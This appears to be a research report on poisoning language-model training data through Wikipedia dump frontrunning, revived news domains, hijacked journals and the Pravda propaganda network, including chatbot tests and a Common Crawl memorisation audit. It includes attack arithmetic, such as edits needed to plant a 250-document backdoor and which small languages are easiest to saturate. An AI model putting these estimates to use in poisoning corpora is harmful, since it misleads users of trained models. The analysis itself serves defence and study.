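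Suppose that copying takes $T$ hours and that the attacker edits an article as it begins. If the edit lasts $R$ hours, and $R$ is less than $T$, the chance that the software copies the article during that time is $R/T$. Averaged over many edits, this becomes $\Delta/T$, where $\Delta$ is the average time that editors take to detect vandalism. Carlini and colleagues put $\Delta$ at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia, so with copying spread over 24 hours the protected share of articles would be

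$$1-\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 89.6\%.$$

The paper puts the protected share at 89.5%, but its other figures suggest that this is slightly too high. It also reports that about 10% of reversions take more than a day. Those edits would be in place for all 24 hours, which alone brings the average to 2.4 hours. Another 22% or so last between an hour and a day, which adds at least 0.2 hours. The protected share is then at most 89%, or about 84% if that middle group lasts six hours on average.

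Random order would reduce the share of bad edits that reach the dump by two thirds, from about 32% to around 10%, if an attacker could reliably edit an hour before the copying. The 6.5% estimate for frontrunning is already below 10%, but it is a cautious minimum.

Copying articles in random order would be a small change for English Wikipedia, because its dump already took nearly a day. Smaller editions would also have to spread their copying over a longer period, since random order within a two-hour run hardly helps if bad edits last 2.5 hours on average. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not use extra accounts to restore the edit after an editor removes it.

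### Holding the dump for a day

The other proposal is for the Foundation to copy the articles, wait while editors find and revert vandalism as usual, and apply those reversions to the copy before publishing it. From the English data, Carlini and colleagues calculated that extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

The Foundation would have to accept corrections only from trusted moderators. Otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to remove good text from the copy, too late for anyone to restore it. Even then, an attacker could choose articles that few people watch, or a language with few moderators. A day's wait also would not help against an edit that no one recognises as bad, such as a plausible sentence that cites a propaganda site.

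In May 2026, a Wikimedia engineer counted 467 million reverted revisions across all of the Foundation's wikis (xcollazo, 2026, *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*). Editors had undone 55% of them within 48 hours and 70% within 30 days, but 13% had stood for more than a year. Editors undid 35% in a later calendar month than the one in which they were made, so those edits had not yet been undone at the end of at least one month.

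These figures do not contradict the 90% that Carlini and colleagues reported for a single day. xcollazo counted reversions of every kind, and many probably had nothing to do with vandalism. The thirty wikis where the highest share of reversions came in a later month were all editions of Wiktionary, the Foundation's dictionary, and the share was at least 96% in each. That looks more like routine maintenance of dictionary entries than a failure to notice abuse. The older figures are the better guide to vandalism in encyclopedia articles.

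### How the Foundation makes dumps in 2026

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the problem, before publishing. The Wikimedia Foundation has since rebuilt much of its dump system, but for other reasons. According to its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), the Foundation wanted to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old way of exporting pages.

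*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records the Wikimedia Foundation's decision in January 2026 to publish the new system's files alongside the old ones and to make all dumps monthly. The mid-month run ended so abruptly that users asked why the 20 January dump had not started. An attacker now has half as many dumps to target, though each one remains the latest for longer. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old page dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new files.

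The new system reads articles from a central table instead of visiting them one by one. The table holds the current text of every page on every wiki, and the Wikimedia Foundation updates it daily, according to its *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). A second table holds every past revision. The exports begin on the 1st of the month. In a full run described in the Foundation's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), exporting the complete history of English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours.

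The 6.5% estimate therefore does not apply to the new files, because it depended on the software reaching different articles at different, predictable times. It is unclear whether the new files are easier or harder to frontrun. The export date is still public, and an attacker would no longer need to predict a separate time for each article, but the Foundation's account of the exports does not give the exact cut-off for edits.

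Neither of the proposed defences appears in the Foundation's records of the change. The daily update does not work as a holding period, because it delays reversions as well as bad edits and so gives editors no extra time. For one day in August 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* reports that 99.6% of changes reached the history table within 24 hours. The Foundation's plans also left little time for a real holding period. An early goal in its *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* was to publish the files with a delay of no more than two days, and the English history export takes more than half of that time.

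The Wikimedia Foundation added SHA-256 hashes to the new files while working on *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). As with images, the hashes cannot reveal a bad edit that was already in the table when the files were exported.

The Wikimedia Foundation still uses the old system to produce the pages-articles file, which contains articles and templates without the talk pages, and an engineer wrote that there was no plan to remove it. The file is an obvious choice for a curator who wants only encyclopedia text. The Foundation has moved the old system to new scheduling software since 2022, so its pace may be less regular than when Carlini and colleagues measured it.

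Curators could also act without waiting for the Foundation. The full-history files contain every revision of a page, including bad edits and their reversions, so a curator could select, for each article, the latest revision that had stood for at least a day. This would achieve much the same as holding the dump, but the curator would have to process a far larger file and would lose the most recent day of good edits.

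Some developers no longer rely on dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, streams changes as they happen, so a developer's existing corpus can receive a reversion soon after the bad edit. A copy frozen for training could still contain a bad edit that hasn't yet been reverted, but outsiders are unlikely to know when the developer will freeze one.

### How much of a corpus Wikipedia supplies

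Graf and colleagues object that earlier poisoning research focused on sources that make up little of a modern corpus. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Even if an attacker altered 6.5% of those articles, the altered documents would be about 0.004% of the corpus, and most of the text in each would still be genuine.

Small shares can matter, though. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. At a success rate of one in fifteen, getting 250 altered articles into a dump would take about 3,850 edits. That is far fewer than the millions in the original calculation, but it would still be hard to make that many edits around a single dump without being noticed, particularly if they all contained the same unusual trigger.

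Wikipedia's share also varies widely between corpora. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train the original BERT, but only 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. WikiText, a dataset for training and testing language models, consists entirely of Wikipedia text. Smaller datasets for particular tasks also draw on Wikipedia, including WikiQA, for answering questions, with more than 30,000 downloads, and WikiBio, for writing biographies, with more than 19,000. If a dataset like WikiBio included an altered sentence about a person, a model trained on it would learn to describe people partly from that sentence.

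Wikipedia also has more influence on large corpora than its share of documents suggests. Curators who add it by hand may exempt it from the filters that discard most web pages. If they also repeat it during training, the model trains on a planted sentence several times. In a corpus with source labels, that sentence would also be labeled as coming from Wikipedia.

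## Defunct news sites revived under real reporters' names (2023–2025)

Unlike a Wikipedia editor, the operator of a news site can backdate a false sentence and keep others from removing it. Someone who takes over a defunct newspaper's website can do the same under the paper's name, which readers and perhaps curators still trust.

A publication's name can end up on false articles in three ways. A stranger may acquire its former domain, often after the registration has lapsed. A stranger may also imitate an active publication at a lookalike address. Or a company may buy the brand, dismiss the staff and fill the site with machine-written text. A curator who sorts pages by address cannot tell a revived domain from the original publication, but will see a lookalike as a different site. After a sale, the address still correctly identifies the source because the brand's owner approved the articles,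 but the bylines can be false.

### The Ashland Daily Tidings

The Ashland Daily Tidings was a newspaper in southern Oregon, founded in 1876. After it closed, a website using its name appeared at dailytidings.com and listed eight reporters on its staff page. Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*, tried to find all eight for Oregon Public Broadcasting. Two were correspondents for the Daily Mail in London, and two had worked as journalists in southern Oregon. Another two had sparse social media profiles that pointed to South Africa, and one had no online presence as a journalist anywhere else. The eighth was Joe Minihane, a British travel writer.

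Ten stories published under Minihane's name in his supposed first month would have required him to travel more than 1,200 miles around Oregon. The real Minihane had visited the state once, for a holiday in Portland, and learned of the articles from OPB. He had already lost his personal website that March, in an otherwise unconnected theft that used the same method. After he failed to renew the domain, someone filled the site with praise of his journalism and links to an essay-writing service.

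The articles were mostly real local journalism that the operators had apparently put through rewording software. In a radio interview, *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* (Van Wing, 2024), Haas said the site published 250 to 400 articles a month and named OPB, the Oregonian, Willamette Week and Jefferson Public Radio among its sources. The copying exposed the site when OPB reporters recognised their own stories, as did the staff of Ashland.news, a local site run by former Tidings editor Bert Etling.

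Once OPB began contacting the people on the staff page, the operators removed more than half of them and put other names on existing stories. A crawler that visited one of those stories before and after the change would have recorded two different authors, and there is no reason to trust the second name more than the first. A curator could notice the switch only by comparing the two copies, and most curators keep a single copy of each article.

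Nobody has established who runs the site. Its pages name Difference Media, LLC as the owner since 2021, but that company publishes Christian music and told OPB that it owns no newspapers. The last real owner, Steve Saslow, still holds the Tidings trademark. His lawyers told him that the operators were outside the United States, probably in China, and that he could spend $100,000 without finding them, so he decided not to try. Google removed its ads from some pages after OPB sent it evidence, but they were still on the home page on 2 December 2024. In January 2025, *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reported that the site was still publishing new articles almost every day.

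### Why the closing date varies

OPB's investigation gives 2023 as the year the Tidings closed, but other accounts give 2021. *Medford Mail Tribune moves to online-only format* (Battaglia, 2022) reports that the owner shut the paper in August 2021 and moved its coverage into the larger Mail Tribune. OPB (2023) itself referred to the paper's "2021 demise" when the Mail Tribune folded in January 2023. In 2023, Saslow's company, Rosebud Media, closed altogether and, by OPB's account, the web domains of both papers went inactive.

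Ashland.news corrected this when it republished Haas's investigation, reporting that the Tidings ended in 2021 and its parent company in 2023. It also added a September 2021 screenshot of a notice that the paper's site at ashlandtidings.com would shut on 5 October. The revived address is different, so the paper had used at least two.

The correction weakens one of OPB's arguments. The radio interview's presenter treated the claim that Difference Media bought the paper in 2021 as impossible because the paper had closed in 2023. If the paper had already closed in 2021, the date alone does not disprove the claim, and the company's denial is better evidence against it.

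Genuine and false Tidings articles can share one domain. A curator can tell them apart more reliably by checking whether a page was crawled before the domain changed hands than by relying on the date printed on it. If the new operators took the domain after January 2023, as OPB's account implies, any page crawled there before that month came from the real paper. A curator could keep those copies and drop the rest, but would first have to know about the takeover.

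### TUAW and its rewritten archive

The operators in the Tidings case put false names on current news, while the buyer of The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) also recreated the site's past. AOL had closed this technology blog in 2015, and Yahoo later held the domain. According to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024), the relaunched site carried a statement that Yahoo had sold the domain to Web Orange Limited in 2024. Slashdot's *iLounge and the Unofficial Apple Weblog Are Back* describes the firm as a Hong Kong web advertising company.

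The sale did not include the old articles, so the new owner produced reworded versions of the copies in the Internet Archive. MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) reports that there were thousands of these, and that the same firm had bought and revived iLounge, another defunct Apple site, some years earlier. The owner also published new articles, many nearly identical to stories on MacRumors and elsewhere. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reports that the author pages listed dozens of people who had worked at TUAW, each with an AI-generated portrait.

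One of those people, Christina Warren, exposed the site on Threads. She had last written for TUAW in 2009. Tsai (2024) reproduces a post in which she said more than 1,500 articles carried her name. Some dated back to 2004, before she joined in 2007, so the new owner had also credited her with other people's work. After Engadget published its story, the operators changed "Christina Warren" to "Mary Brown" and gave many of her former colleagues similarly generic names.

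TUAW is the clearest case here of text with a false author and a false date at a genuine web address. Software wrote the articles in or around 2024, but the archive dated them to the 2000s. The number of articles also matters if a curator labels text by author. If Warren had written 500 genuine articles for the blog, three quarters of the articles under her name would now be falsely attributed. However, many of the false articles summarise real TUAW articles, so a model trained on them would learn more errors about who wrote what, and in what style, than about Apple.

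### How common revived domains are

Kate Knibbs of Wired reported that the old domain of the Clayton County Register, an Iowa newspaper founded in 1926 that merged with a neighbour in 2020, had filled up with machine-written investment articles (Kennedy, 2024, *How a former Iowa newspaper’s name was hijacked to produce AI-generated clickbait*). She also found that one Serbian entrepreneur, Nebojša Vujinović, ran more than 2,000 such sites, including the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and a former official Vatican site (Online Journalism Awards, *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*). She reached him by writing to the e-mail address on one of the sites, the women's blog The Hairpin (WNYC Studios, *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*).

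Many defunct newspaper domains are available. Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* cites a New York Times report that at least 2,500 American newspapers closed between 2005 and mid-2022. Not all of their domains are available, since some publishers keep paying for them, and the figure is not a count of revived sites.

### Academic journals

Fraudsters used lapsed domains to impersonate academic journals before cheap machine-written text existed. They copy a journal's title, ISSN (its identifying number) and website, then charge researchers to publish. In 2015 the science journalist John Bohannon checked about 12,000 journals in a major index and found that 24 had recently lost their domains, according to Plagiarism Today's *How to Steal an Entire Academic Journal*. Most of the buyers were ordinary domain traders, but two of the domains led to working imitation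 journals and at least one more to a half-finished one.

*Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (Abalkina, 2023) describes three more recent cases. The Russian Law Journal stopped publishing in 2021, its domain expired at the end of 2022, and a copy of the journal was online by January 2023. The domain of the Journal of Academic Leadership was on sale for $3,000 in December 2021 and had a buyer by March 2022. Nick Wise, a researcher at Cambridge, noticed in May 2023 that the third journal, Lampyrid, had been hijacked. Abalkina does not name the fraudulent publishers, who owned the domains in all three cases.

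Here the source is false but the author may well be genuine, because the researchers who pay the fee presumably want their own names on their papers. Checking the journal against a trusted list does not help either. Clarivate, which runs the citation database Web of Science, still linked to the hijacked Russian Law Journal site from its list of approved journals. The database had also indexed 59 papers under the journal's name for 2022 and 2023, all suspect because the real journal was no longer publishing.

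Editage's *How to spot a hijacked journal* reports that Abalkina found 383 papers from three hijacked journals in the World Health Organization's database of COVID-19 research. Some were easy to recognise, such as articles on COVID-19 in a journal of linguistics. A curator who uses a well-known database instead of the open web can therefore still collect falsely attributed text.

There is also a systematic way to find fake journals, which the newspapers in these cases lacked. Hijackers often reuse old papers and page templates across their sites, so Abalkina compared the archives of journals with similar titles and found more than 60 hijacked domains. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn research, built a public list on this work, and the list had reached 400 entries by the time the site interviewed her. Curators could use it as a blocklist. The list covers every kind of hijacked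 journal, including clones on newly registered domains, so the total does not show how often fraudsters exploit a lapsed domain registration.

### Lookalike addresses

The best documented case of lookalike news sites is a Russian campaign that investigators call Doppelganger. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of 32 of the campaign's domains, most of which people abroad had leased from American registrars and registries. The department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written by an FBI agent, attributes the campaign to Russian companies, chiefly Social Design Agency and Structura, working under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. These are allegations, but they draw on the companies' own records, including notes of meetings with Kremlin officials.

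One of the domains, washingtonpost.pm, copied the Washington Post's layout and logo, and its menus linked to the real newspaper's site. Its articles argued against American support for Ukraine under the name and photograph of a real Post journalist. FBI agents recovered six of the articles from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, and found none of them on the Post's site or in the journalist's published work.

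The page's metadata might mislead a curator who accepts articles only from washingtonpost.com, even though the address would not. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that the campaign reused the source code of the sites it imitated, so an extractor that read the site's name from that code would probably return the real newspaper's name.

A general web crawler may never have reached these articles, though. Search engines mostly did not index the sites, and a visitor to a bare domain saw a blank page or an error. Only full article links worked, and the operators spread them through fake social media accounts and paid advertisements. The copies in the Wayback Machine show that an archive could collect the pages once it had the links. Other Russian networks publish openly on their own domains, which makes their articles easier to crawl.

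### Brands that change hands

In the third situation, the domain usually has a known owner who paid for it. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that Brown Brothers Media bought established online publications and added many thousands of AI-generated articles a month, some credited to invented writers. In 2025 the company advertised more than 50 million page views a month. It deleted large amounts of material when the reporters began asking questions. On 30 September, Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that it had stopped publishing, at least for now. Another company, Paradise Media of Puerto Rico, took over Philadelphia Weekly, a paper founded in 1971, and by late 2023 the site carried occasional articles about sex, according to Axios' *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (2023).

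Some owners have kept using real names, which harms a real person's record in a way that invented writers do not. Clickout Media, which earns money from casino links, let the writer Ben Touati go in March 2026. That May, he found his byline on five articles he had not written at Esports Insider, one of the company's sites. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Touati filed a claim under European data protection law, after which the company moved the articles to another name. In July, 28 casino articles appeared under his byline. Unlike Saslow and Minihane, Touati had a company to complain to, but his complaint did not stop the practice.

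Readers can seldom tell from a page whether a publication has changed hands. In *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) found that centraljersey.com, the shared site of several New Jersey papers, credited at least three journalists with articles they had not written and showed photographs of other people as theirs. One of the three, Andrew Martins, had left in 2018 but had a byline from July 2026. Most of his real work had disappeared from the site. A crawler that first visited in 2026 would have found the false articles and missed most of the real ones.

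### Did any of it reach a training corpus?

Neither the journalists nor the FBI reported tracing a false article to Common Crawl or a training corpus. The journalists were investigating fraud and the FBI was investigating propaganda, so neither had a reason to check. It would be easy to look up the domains in Common Crawl's public records, but a match would show only that the crawler had collected a page, not that the page survived filtering.

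The Tidings site earned advertising money from its visitors, the hijacked journals charged researchers, and Doppelganger targeted voters, so none of the operators needed language models to read their text. These cases are therefore evidence that outsiders can publish under a trusted name for months or years, but not that anyone has tried to change a model this way or that a model has learned anything from the text.

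Some of the text would be hard to filter out because reworded news is fluent, in the right language, and different enough from the original that most searches for near-copies miss it. With FineWeb's settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.5 count as duplicates only about 5% of the time. In a corpus like FineWeb, a false Tidings article would probably keep the newspaper's domain but lose Minihane's name.

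## Content farms and the Pravda network (2024–2026)

Content farms rely on volume, unlike revived newspaper sites, which use the reputation of a closed paper. Their operators publish so many pages that search engines and crawlers will pick up some of them. Most content farms exist to sell advertising. The Pravda network spreads Russian propaganda and has hardly any readers, but researchers have examined it closely for its effect on language models.

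### Growth and sources

Viginum, a French agency, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. NewsGuard reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network, whose name is Russian for "truth", is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), the first Pravda site, in German, went online in February 2023, and English, French, Spanish and Polish versions followed in June.

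Two years later, the American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and subdomains (*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, 2025). Many redirected to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. Most targeted a country, some targeted speakers of a language such as Basque, and others covered NATO or a head of state such as Emmanuel Macron. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but the network had more than 150 sites in over eighty languages by spring 2026. These figures come from *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network, attempting to shape Ukraine’s image abroad* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

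All of the sites' content is copied. Software takes articles from Russian media and posts from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, translates them and publishes them around the clock. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, written with the Finnish company CheckFirst in April 2025, lists the news outlets that the sites cited most often: TASS (136,000 articles), RIA Novosti (99,000), Lenta (89,000), Komsomolskaya Pravda (59,000) and RT (54,000). Together these account for only about 12% of the network's articles. Telegram supplied much of the rest, including 53,600 articles from a single French-language channel. Maldita.es' *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025) found that almost 60% of posts on the sites aimed at Spain linked to Telegram channels.

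### How many articles

The most frequently quoted figure, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is actually a projected annual rate. The American Sunlight Project randomly chose ten of the 97 sites and counted 48 hours of articles on each in January and February 2025. The average was 213.4 per site, which across 97 sites gives about 20,700 articles every two days (the project printed 20,273, which fits 95 sites), or more than 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard then mistakenly presented this rate as the number of articles published in 2024.

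The sample of ten sites was also small, given how much the sites varied in output. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and the site aimed at the United States, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 in 48 hours. A different ten sites could have halved the estimate or more than doubled it.

CheckFirst later counted the articles through the interface the sites use to load them. It found about 3.7 million by April 2025, so the sites in its data must have published fewer than 3.6 million in 2024, though the projected rate was about right. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put the total at more than 5.8 million in November 2025. If the two counts cover the same sites, the network added about 10,000 articles a day in between. Output varied a lot around that average. The encyclopaedia article *Pravda network* cites a count by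 The Times of more than 350,000 articles in February 2025, or 12,500 a day, and the daily figure reached 23,000 that May.

### The "LLM grooming" hypothesis

Few people read the network's content. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for placing propaganda online in bulk so that developers of large language models (LLMs) collect it and their models repeat its claims.

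The project inferred this intent mainly from how badly the sites serve human readers. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. Automatic translation leaves mistakes such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of states that includes Brazil and Russia. Yet Viginum had found that the operators worked to raise the sites' position in search results. The project also noted that the first Pravda site appeared only months after ChatGPT's release.

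These facts fit other motives too. The American Sunlight Project itself named two that could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites pick up the articles, or to show people the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim more believable. EDMO suggested that the target was the European elections of June 2024, because the operators had registered every Pravda domain for just long enough to cover them. This is weak evidence because one year is an ordinary registration period, though the German site's two-year registration also fits the idea. According to the opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, some researchers think the network exists to make Russia look influential to Western observers.

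The argument from timing is even weaker. ISD dates the wider network to 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so its operators were already republishing propaganda in bulk when chatbots arrived. One would also expect poor pages with few readers from a cheap automated operation whose managers are judged on how much they publish rather than how many people read it.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who runs fake local news sites, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard argues that the Pravda network is doing what Dougan described. His speech is the plainest statement of intent and shows that pro-Kremlin propagandists had the idea by then, but he was not speaking for TigerWeb.

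### What chatbots repeated

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social in Ukraine, which he had not done, six of the ten accepted the premise.

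In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four of the same products that April (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) and got a very different result. They entered each of 13 prompts four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three dealt with widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

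| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the prompts and in how answers were counted. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for misinformation. If the chatbots had produced it for all of those prompts and none of the others, the total would still have been 33%, so the headline figure does not show how often ordinary users would encounter a false claim. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The two results are fairly close on links to Pravda articles, which take less judgement to count.

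Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. They acknowledge that their own sample is limited. The 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, and by their percentages Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Copilot gave nearly all the answers with Pravda links.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds whatever sources exist. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts based on obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from the three prompts on widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompt.

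Three prompts are weak evidence for that contrast. The two explanations also overlap, because a network that translates everything it can find will fill many data voids even if its operators aren't targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, and this one does not. That is a good argument about the operators' intent, but their intent doesn't change the answer a user gets when asking about a neglected subject.

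Later checks suggest that chatbots improved. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots repeated Pravda claims or gave non-answers 24% of the time, compared with almost 52% in March, although the tested claims may have differed. According to UTS (2025), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot in November, and both chatbots called the claims false.

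### Live search and training

Neither test shows what a model learned in training. A chatbot with web access can search for pages after the user asks a question, and the links in its answer normally come from that search. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. The chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching, because NewsGuard published its report in early March, and no developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time.

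NewsGuard's report first described an attack on the chatbots' "retrieved data", but later also discussed saturated training data. Journalists then conflated the two. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), presented the 33% as evidence about training. The difference matters for defence because a chatbot's operator can drop a site from its searches at once but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

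The data-void result doesn't rule out an effect through training either. Propaganda may make up most of a model's training text on a neglected subject, while the same articles would be a tiny share of the text on a popular one. So grooming that worked through training would also show up mostly in answers to narrow questions, the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues took as evidence against grooming.

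### The DFRLab audit of Common Crawl

DFRLab's April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, examined training data more directly. It searched Common Crawl's records for pages from several influence operations, then tested whether a model could reproduce such material from memory.

Common Crawl had archived 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site by November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the rise partly to the site's files for crawlers, which specify the pages they may visit and, in the sitemap, list addresses to collect. The site had already published 257,800 articles by April 2025, so the archive held at most about 16% of its articles. Forty thousand pages are about 0.002% of the two billion in a single monthly crawl.

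For the memory test, the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta, which means that anyone can download and run it. A base model has only learned to continue text and has had no further training as a chat assistant. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The results varied:

| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Recited by the model |
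|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Could not be tested |
| An RT article of January 2023 on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Doppelganger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge sites' own articles | Pages without article text | No |
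| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One almost word for word, plus some companies' phone numbers and addresses |

The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the audit provides no evidence that any model has learned from the network. DFRLab's summary that training data "has already been compromised" combines two separate findings. The Pravda articles were in the crawl, but the text the model recited came from RT and a press release.

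Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content under other names. Common Crawl missed their articles by accident, because the sites load the text with a program that runs in the visitor's browser, and the crawler stores a page's code without running it. The archived copy of every article page that DFRLab checked lacked the article text. Paid press releases on the same sites did not need the program, so the crawler collected them in full.

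The press release that the model recited advertised an Iraq War documentary by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. CGTN had also distributed the release through the news service PR Newswire, so the model may have learned it from a copy on another site. The model may also have learned the RT article from a copy, since other sites could have reposted it. A recited text was probably in the training data, but recitation doesn't show which website it came from or whether the model would repeat its claims in answer to a normal question.

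Models memorise only some of their training text, usually text that occurs many times, so Meta could have trained on the Doppelganger pages even though its model did not recite them. DFRLab concluded from this result that archiving by Common Crawl does not guarantee a place in a training corpus. That conclusion is correct, and DFRLab notes that Meta removes duplicates and filters its data by quality, but the result does not show that the pages were excluded. DFRLab also reports individual examples without a success rate, so it is unclear how unusual the RT article was.

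### Did the articles pass a developer's filters?

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who had worked on data for the language model Teuken, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the network and found almost two million matches for 2024. A search of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company Nvidia, found 21,998 matches in the high-quality part (30 per million documents) and 6,920 in the low-quality part (2 per million).

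The likelier explanation for this result is that many of the matches came from real newspapers, not that quality filters favor Pravda articles over ordinary web pages. Pravda is also the name of a Slovak daily, and Ukrainska Pravda is a leading Ukrainian news site. Slovak and Ukrainian each made up about a third of Brandizzi's documents, while French, the language of the network's busiest country site, was not among the top five. The matches also go back to 2013. Brandizzi left out English because it would have required too much computation.

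Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the documents from Common Crawl to be hardcore propaganda. At the same rate, the high-quality part of Nemotron would contain about 590 such documents. That is more than the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in one experiment, but those 250 shared a trigger, which general propaganda lacks.

Removing duplicates should also blunt the network's main technique. When dozens of Pravda sites carry the same English article, a curator who removes near-copies keeps only one. Translations survive because they share few word sequences with the original, so an article in thirty languages can enter a corpus thirty times. As with lapsed domains, planted text could make up the largest share in languages with little text on the web, such as Scottish Gaelic or Maori.

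### How reposting changes the apparent source

Copying also hides where a text came from. A TASS report first appears at TASS's address, but its French translation has the address of a Pravda site. If a Wikipedia editor relies on that translation, the resulting sentence has Wikipedia's address. Even though the crawler records each address correctly, a curator who excludes TASS because it is state media could still collect the claim from both the Pravda site and Wikipedia.

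In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. The Russian edition had 922 of these links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together nearly four fifths of the total. The English edition had 133. Smaller editions also had links, with 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, both minority languages of Russia.

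DFRLab sees signs of a deliberate effort to shape the historical record, but a count of links cannot show who added them or why. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com and other older sites in the network, and many of the Russian pages were biographies or covered local politics. An editor looking for a source on a regional election might have found one of these sites first. Unlike an edit timed for a snapshot, an ordinary citation can stay for years because nobody sees anything wrong with it.

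ISD found 919 sites outside the network that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025, and its analysts read one page from each of the 303 that published in English. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned its Russian origin without explaining that it belonged to an influence operation, and 3% did explain this. On the remaining 5%, the link appeared somewhere marginal, such as a comment section.

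More than three quarters of the 303 were commentary sites, but pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also treated a Pravda article as reliable. A corpus builder has good reason to include those publications. ISD looked only at pages that already contained a link, so its sample can't be used to estimate how often writers make this mistake. A link also doesn't prove that the writer repeated a false claim. But search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even a page that refutes a Pravda article can help that article rank higher.

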